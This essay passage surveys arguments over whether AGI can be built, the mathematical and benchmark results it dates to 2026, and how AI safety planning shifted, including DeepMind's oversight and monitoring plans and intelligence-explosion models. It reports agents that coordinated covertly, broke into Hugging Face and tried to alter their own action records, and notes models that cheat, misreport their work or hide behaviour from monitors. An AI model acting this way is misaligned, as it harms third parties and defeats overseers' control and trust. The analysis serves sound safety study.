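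Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun. His May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, starts from the premise that human-level intelligence is possible because "brains are biological machines", and adds that a computer with human learning ability would also have the advantages Hinton saw in digital systems. That July, he told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised him, and that human-level AI, which he and others had thought decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or decades. He later admitted that he had paid too little attention to the risks, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work. His admission gives some support to Russell's suspicion about insiders' motives, but it comes from only one insider.

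Neither man had ever called AGI impossible. They moved from "not for decades" to "perhaps soon", and most of the famous changes of mind since 2020 have also been about timing. Scott Aaronson, for example, suggested in 2009 that machines far beyond human intelligence might be a few thousand years away. On 19 November 2026, someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and waking the next morning to news of the proof.

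### Surveys since 2020

Researchers as a group moved in the same direction. In late 2023, AI Impacts put its 2016 questions to 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from a survey the year before. The 50% date for machines able to do every job was 2116. The wording of the question still shifted the date by about 70 years, and the forecasts are no more reliable than those of 2016.

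In a survey that AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. Sceptics quote this figure more than any other, but the question was about one method. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible would agree with the 76%, and so would someone who expects it in 2030 after one more advance in method. The figure also can't be compared with the 25% of AAAI Fellows who answered "never" in 2016, because the Fellows were asked when superintelligence would arrive, not about methods.

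Events since then have not settled whether the 76% were right, because it is unclear what still counts as a current approach. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 processors. The size of the run suggests scaling, but OpenAI has not published Astra's design, which may depend just as much on ideas that nobody had in early 2025.

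### The results of 2026

The most dramatic evidence came from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list some of the results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. On 6 October the company announced 722 manuscripts, each of which, according to Häggström, solves a well-known open problem.

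On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines much about how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it the next day and found every step valid.

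Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was that somebody would settle the problem in 2035, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. These forecasts put the date too late but did not claim impossibility, though the people who made them already knew about the results of September and October.

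De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof has to give people understanding, which millions of lines of code do not. Mathematicians do want to know why a theorem is true, so this is a reasonable complaint about the value of the result, but it has little bearing on what machines can do. For 167 years nobody had found any valid argument for the Riemann hypothesis, even one that people couldn't understand.

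Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

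In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard the group expects of an employee on any task. Human graders scored the work against that standard, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

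These findings are compatible. METR's tasks are largely in software, and its 27-hour figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI wanted work it could use, and one bad judgement can spoil an otherwise competent report. Epoch AI is one small organisation grading its own kind of work, so the sample is narrow, but the result is what one would expect if training works best where a computer can check the answer.

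### "AGI has arrived"

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models already qualified as AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is a special kind of task because a program that predicts text well has to learn a lot about the world, and people can then ask it for almost anything. Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in people, since brain damage can destroy it and leave someone able to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

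Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a broader case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that language models are generally intelligent by the standards people apply to one another, which do not require perfection or mastery of every subject. This argument works well against critics who cite a single silly mistake as proof that a model is not intelligent. It works less well against the objection that models lack an ability every healthy person has, such as learning steadily from experience over months.

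The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 brought the claim to a much larger audience. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. In the interview with Stratechery before the release, he was vaguer about the timing, saying "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He expected one of them to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had not happened that way.

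Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. He added that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot (2026). In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

Commercial interest in AGI doesn't make a claim about it false, but it is a reason to ask how the claim defines AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also said that it was "sort of" here. Walsh replied in Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, that the term is not so meaningless to a company that has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, counts a system that works "within a specific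 domain under close supervision" as a first stage of AGI, so its definition doesn't require the system to be general.

### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, responded within a week by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted.

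The proposals differ widely. Turing's game tests conversation. The Lovelace Test checks whether a machine can produce something its designers cannot explain from its design, which turns Lady Lovelace's objection into an experiment. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a robot into an unfamiliar house to make coffee. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. For the conversation test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, though Astra had scores on newer tests, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

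OpenAI's own definition of AGI is among the standards that Astra has not been shown to meet. The company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026). The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

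Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on test conditions. The same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can access and remember. ARC Prize's left Astra with only its own notes, while OpenAI's preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed older material when the record grew long.

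| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

ARC Prize's figures suggest that Astra could work out nearly all the games with little effort, and that much of its trouble under the standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning. On the games it solved both with and without that reasoning, it used about half as much text when it kept it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect from July, when similar changes tripled an earlier model's results.

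People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the 99.9% figure is a fairer comparison with human players. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies' models, since they all use the same interface. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too. That seems strict, because a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes might also do badly.

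### The wrong method

Few of the best-known doubters now say that no machine could ever be generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, makes the narrower claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to a late-November Chinese news report, 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

He has supported this in talks with a simple calculation. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion pieces of text of about three bytes each, or roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some two million bytes a second passing along the optic nerves:

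16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

So a small child has already seen as much data as the model has read, and far more than the child could ever read. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know about the world by seeing and acting in it. He wants to build "world models", systems that learn to predict physical events and the effects of their own actions.

The number of bytes is weaker evidence than it seems. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and children who are born blind grow up intelligent without any of this data. Touch and movement may matter more than bandwidth. The leading models also now train on images as well as text, and Astra operates a computer by looking at the screen. LeCun could therefore be right about text, and the companies he criticises could still build AGI. Brockman disagrees with him even about text, saying of text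 models in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "it is going to go to AGI".

LeCun's better evidence comes from physical tasks. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his remark in Seoul that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, whereas any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has already spent some 16 years moving about, but the gap is real and AI's success in mathematics has not closed it.

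François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, objected that the industry had confused memorised skill with the ability to handle a new problem. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that GPT-4.5 was enormously larger than the models of 2019, yet scored only about 10% on his original test, on which people score above 95%. ARC-AGI-3 looked even harder at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Chollet had set out in advance what would count against his view, and he changed his estimate when it happened with GPT-6 Astra. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward.

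The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. ARC Prize found that Astra writes itself notes in its own compact shorthand, recording objects, rules and plans. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". It may be, but if a language model developed the shorthand in ordinary training, then a method Marcus thought inadequate has produced the symbols and rules he thought it lacked. If OpenAI built in special machinery for symbols, he was also right that the method was inadequate. Marcus himself complains that nobody outside the company knows how the system works, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

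Marcus was also cautious about the mathematics. In September 2024, he accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it was no sign of AGI, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. By that standard, a doctoral student with a good supervisor would lack general intelligence. It is also unlikely that anyone gave the same attention to each of OpenAI's 722 results.

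Marcus has a stronger point about checking. He is right that success in a field with perfect checking is weak evidence about fields without it. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that many people built over years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. That comparison goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software and analyses data centres.

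How much this limits AI depends on how many important tasks a computer can check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. A researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but it is much harder to measure whether a research programme is worth pursuing.

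### An empty term

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) reject the question of whether AGI can be built, calling AGI a vague term whose definitions suit whoever is selling it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition", while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI draws public money, discourages regulation and gives politicians an excuse to neglect problems such as homelessness and climate change in the hope that AGI will solve them.

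Much of this is fair as a description of how people use the word, and Altman now half agrees. But people can misuse a word that refers to something real. Hanna and Bender also describe a chatbot as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words, and they treat its wider usefulness as an illusion. Bender had co-written the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Aaronson used as a joke in his title. The early models did learn to predict words. Whether a program that does this can also do mathematics has to be tested, and the tests of 2026 contradicted Hanna and Bender's view.

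*The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar verdict mathematically, leaving AGI undefined until someone chooses the tasks and their weights. Suppose a system must average 90% to qualify, and it succeeds at all office work but fails at all household repairs. It qualifies if repairs make up 10% of the tasks, but if they make up 10.1%, it scores 89.9% and falls short. The paper is correct that the result depends on the weights, but every test with a pass mark has borderline cases like this, and they don't make the ability being tested meaningless.

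The paper also shows that no computer program can always determine correctly whether another program is an AGI. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in the 1950s. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. No program can decide correctly, for every program it receives, whether that program has such a property. Being an AGI is one such property, so even an AGI could not be an infallible AGI detector.

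Whether a program sorts lists correctly is also undecidable in general, but programmers prove that particular sorting programs are correct all the time. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove things about some systems and collect evidence about others. And if claims that AGI exists are undefined until someone names the tasks, so are claims that it is impossible.

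### What machines would never do

Several predictions from earlier decades can now be checked, as can a more recent one from LeCun. In a 2022 podcast, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly.

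| What a machine would never do | Who said so | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell that a toy box is in a playpen and not a writing pen | Bar-Hillel | Failed |
| Keep up easy, intelligent-sounding conversation | Penrose | Failed |
| Learn from text that objects move with the table under them | LeCun | Failed |
| Originate anything | Lovelace, as Turing's opponents read her | Failed, unless all the credit goes to the people who trained and guided the machine |
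| Cope with an open, changing world as people do | Landgrebe and Smith | Undecided |
| Recognise a truth that its own formal system cannot prove | Lucas | No test of ability settles it |
| Understand what its symbols mean | Searle | No test of ability settles it |

The failed predictions all named something an observer could watch a machine do. Searle's argument survives because he allowed from the start that a machine might do everything a person does, and Lucas's survives because it is about proof in a fixed system. Neither argument gains support from having survived. Landgrebe and Smith's claim also survives, but it is about performance. Robots that could run a household or cars that could drive anywhere would be strong evidence against it, but neither exists yet.

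Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have made the most useful attempt to set a test in advance. At the end of 2024 they bet on ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027, including following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them, but he wrote this before that autumn's mathematical results.

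Walsh suggested a quicker check, which is to look for "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. He told Information Age he was sure someone would find some, and he is probably right. But such a failure would show only a fault in one model, and each new release has failed at fewer of these tasks.

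## How safety research changed once AGI became the working assumption

In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted scientists to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. By 2025 Google DeepMind was allowing for one in its plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company hopes to build AGI without severe harm to humanity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for AI that does its own research and development (R&D). Two of its 22 authors were on the 2009 panel: Eric Horvitz, who commissioned the panel, and Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist whom AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists as a participant.

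### Two sets of urgent questions

| Subject | Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Shah and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malware that studies its victims | Keeping dangerous abilities, and the models themselves, from attackers |
| Human control | Smooth handover between machine and person | Supervising machines whose work people cannot judge unaided |
| Unexpected behaviour | Verifying what complex systems might do | Training against it, and limiting the damage if training fails |
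| Intelligence explosion | Defining it, and telling the public it is unlikely | Measuring how much AI research AI does, and preparing for the result |
| Responsibility | Who pays for a machine's costly mistake | What a developer must show before going further |
| Privacy | AI methods that protect it | Not a main subject |

Several of Horvitz and Selman's concerns carried over. The main difference is how capable people expect the machine to be. The panel pictured a person who takes over when the machine can't handle a situation, while Shah and colleagues have to plan for a person who can't tell whether the machine has done its job well.

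The table exaggerates the change a little, because it compares a professional society with an AI company and a policy paper. Many researchers still work on privacy and liability. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were already trying to reduce the risk from an intelligence explosion. But they worked at a small institute outside the profession, whereas people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the 2026 paper.

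### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

With most risks from a new technology, Shah and colleagues would have developers release it in stages, watch for trouble and fix what goes wrong. They reject this for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because nobody can afford to wait for the first case. Research then has to begin before there is clear evidence of danger, and they accept that some of it will turn out to be useless. They plan for a machine that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they make five assumptions:

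1. Developers will keep to the present approach, in which systems learn from large amounts of data and computing power. Researchers therefore need reliable ways to judge a learning system's actions, and have to train it on the cases where it is likely to fail.
2. AI will not stop improving at the human level, so people will need AI's help to supervise AI.
3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030. The plan therefore favours safeguards that developers can add to existing systems at short notice.
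4. AI may speed up AI research and so its own improvement. Safety researchers will then have to use AI to keep up.
5. Ability will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it. Researchers can therefore test safeguards on each generation of systems and leave remoter dangers for later.

Christiano made the same assumption about methods in his work on prosaic AGI. Shah and colleagues consider two ways it could fail. If progress stalls, the danger shrinks too, and an unneeded plan does little harm. If developers switch to a different approach, many of the plan's safeguards will no longer fit. LeCun's view that somebody will build AGI in another way would therefore, if correct, do more damage to DeepMind's plan than the sceptics' view that AGI is impossible.

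For the claim that AI will not stop at the human level, their clearest evidence is chess. The best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. Under the rating system, the program's expected score against that player is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(3643 − 2882)/400</sup>) ≈ 0.988

or nearly 99 points from 100 games. Chess is a narrow skill, so this doesn't show that a general system will pass people at everything. Shah and colleagues add that they looked for a principled reason why progress would end at the human level and found none, which they admit is "somewhat anecdotal". They have a better argument in a footnote. Even a machine that only equalled people could do things that people cannot, because its owner could run a great many copies at high speed.

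This assumption leads to what Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight, which aims to judge a machine's output as well as a person could who understood all the reasons behind it and had unlimited time to reflect. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides between them. The judge may recognise a subtle error once the other copy has explained it, even if they might never have noticed it alone. Shah and colleagues think this could work for machines moderately more capable than their supervisors, but don't promise that it would work for superintelligence.

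Thorough checks are expensive, so the plan also includes layered monitoring. Suppose a full check of one action costs $1 and a quick automatic check costs a tenth of a cent. Full checks on a million actions would cost $1 million. Quick checks on all of them, followed by full checks on the most suspicious 1%, would cost $1,000 + $10,000 = $11,000. However, a harmful action that the quick check fails to flag never gets a full check. DeepMind therefore intends to treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access to computers and recording everything it does.

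Shah and colleagues want safety methods that will be ready if AGI comes early, so they set aside the theory of ideal agents and the use of mathematical proof to guarantee a system's behaviour. These were the main interests of the people who planned for AGI before 2012, and Shah and colleagues still consider them worth funding as long-term bets.

Shah and colleagues also postpone work on superintelligence and on "goal drift", in which a system's aims change because it reasons its way to new concepts while in use. They postponed work on goal drift partly because AI seemed poor at learning new skills on the spot, citing Chollet's ARC tests. GPT-6 Astra's results on a later version of the tests have made that reason much weaker. Shah and colleagues had asked researchers to watch for this kind of progress so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible.

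The last two assumptions are also in tension. Ability may rise smoothly with computing power and research effort, but if AI supplies the effort, a year's progress could take weeks. Safety researchers would still meet every stage in order, but with very little time at each. Shah and colleagues propose having each generation of aligned AI help align the next. This works only if the first generation shares the aim. A system that people have merely prevented from doing harm has no reason to do its best on the research, and people would struggle to tell if it did the work badly on purpose.

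### What a trained system has learned

Yudkowsky and the other early planners asked what a powerful machine should value, and expected somebody to build those values in. Developers now train a system and then have to find out what it learned. Suppose a company rewards a programming system when its code passes a set of tests. The system might learn to write good code, or it might learn to make tests pass by any means. The two look the same until a test is faulty or the system can edit one.

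Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system that behaved well in training seems to pursue a different goal in a new situation. They warn that if developers penalise everything a monitor catches, the system may learn to hide the behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up. They also doubt that a developer could yet prove it had solved the problem, because good results in training do not cover every situation the system will meet, and nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to certify it by inspection.

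Chan and colleagues report that AI systems do long research tasks well enough for companies to delegate much of their work to them, but that the systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent what they have done. In their main example, from July 2026, OpenAI had set about 1,200 of its own AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, to work on hacking tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

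The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and five colleagues object to the description of the models as having "gone rogue", because the models have no intentions and cannot bear responsibility (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*). OpenAI had trained them to be very persistent, removed many safeguards, set them tasks that seemed impossible, and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. The models then found a way to succeed that their designers had not intended, as much simpler machines often do.

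They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But they also describe the research problem, since training produced persistence that the company wanted in one place and not in another. The wording does affect the remedy. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, from mistakes, for which they think ordinary testing is enough. They use "knowingly" very broadly, and Hattiangadi and colleagues would reject the word altogether. Even so, ordinary testing is a poor remedy for a system that alters the record of its own tests, whether or not it knows anything.

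### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because better programs can be used in research almost immediately, while better chips need factories and take years to produce.

Companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, rising from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the code is therefore a poor guide to how much of the whole job it can do.

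If AI could do all of it, the research staff would become enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher up to eight hours, so

10<sup>13</sup> / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an expert AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

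More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe this with a model from economics. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, they assume that E grows in proportion to A, since better software provides more or better researchers. The growth rate of A is then

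(1/A) dA/dt = c A<sup>λ−β</sup>

where c is a constant. Everything depends on r = λ/β. If r is below 1, progress slows down as the software improves. If r is above 1, it speeds up. This is a more exact form of the condition missing from Good's argument in 1965.

Averages from three areas of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

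4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's advances at the original pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is much less certain than it looks. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values of r extends well below 1. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. If the doublings continued in the same way forever, the model would predict infinite progress after about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at such extremes, and list other obstacles, including training runs that take three months and experiments that may need ever more computing power. They conclude that an explosion is possible, but that AI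 does not yet contribute enough to start one.

METR has tried to measure that contribution directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They estimated that an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

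Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 in extra speed (0.8 × 0.9), and that without it Anthropic would have progressed about 1.18 times as fast as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but a trend this uncertain, covering only about a year, cannot support such an exact date.

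Better measurements may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Thresholds in place of reassurance

Measurements like these now affect what developers do, which the panel's reassurances never did. A developer can name an ability in advance, test for it, and commit to safeguards once a model has it. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind does this for misuse. The company works out what an attacker could do with AI's help, builds tests for the abilities the attacker would need, and sets the score at which safeguards become necessary. If a model scores below that, the company can argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if somebody tried to misuse it.

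This is a modest and useful impossibility claim. It concerns one model and one type of harm, and testers can refute it. It is also temporary, and Shah and colleagues expected in 2025 that it might soon stop applying. Once it no longer applies, a developer has to show that it would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time.

People who disagree about AGI can accept the same threshold without first settling the argument. Someone who expects a model to cross it next year gets safeguards that are ready, and someone who is certain that no machine will ever cross it loses only the cost of the tests.

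Anthropic has set a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November 2026, in a filing made before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study, read METR's figures as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

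So the threshold worked in the sense that a company publicly admitted reaching it. It is less clear whether the rule binds the company, because Anthropic wrote it, interprets it and controls most of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its size and the way it framed the questions. The report also overlooked that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

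Outsiders are less able than METR to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason if acceleration is dangerous, but the public has to trust the conclusion without seeing the main evidence for it.

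Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on automated research and to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power stations. They add that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one they favour.

### Who shares the assumption?

Planning for AGI is normal at the leading companies and among safety researchers. It was less common in the wider profession when Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

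Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, a name for Omohundro's argument about the robot that resists being switched off. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with methods for supervising very capable systems, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

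Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. This may be true, but familiarity was only weakly correlated with beliefs about risk. The largest correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and worried about risk, and they could account for part of the correlation. Concern may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse.

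Two of Field's other results count against the explanation. Familiarity with alignment or instrumental convergence was not significantly related to thinking that AGI is too far away. Field also gave participants randomly chosen short texts, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and none significantly changed their opinions. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

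### Is the risk minuscule?

Hattiangadi and colleagues think that the whole agenda rests on a false expectation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The case for a serious risk of catastrophe depends on companies building AGI soon.
2. Nobody has a precise plan for building it. If anybody knew how, they would have done it already.
3. The companies are counting on AI to work out the answer, but people who cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves have no reason to think that their machines can.
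4. So the expectation of AGI is pure speculation, and any rational estimate of the risk is tiny.

They compare this with climate change, which is certainly happening. They cite forecasts that AI will use 3% of the world's energy by 2030 and that fossil fuels will meet most of the extra demand. But the world needs to cut emissions by 18% before the end of the decade. Racing to build a machine that might solve the climate crisis could therefore help make the crisis irreversible.

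The risk from AGI is not necessarily tiny just because nobody knows how to build it. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The risk is then 0.5%, or one in 200, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Anyone who claims the risk is minuscule has to show that one of these two chances is minuscule, and not knowing how to build AGI does not show that. Hattiangadi and colleagues describe the claim that AGI is near as "highly uncertain" shortly before treating it as almost certainly false.

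Engineers also did not plan many of the abilities of today's language models, such as GPT-3's ability to translate. The argument that people cannot build a machine that does things they can't do themselves is close to Samuel's belief that the programmer will always be on top. AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. This removes the general reason for thinking that AI systems can't design better minds, though it does not show that they will.

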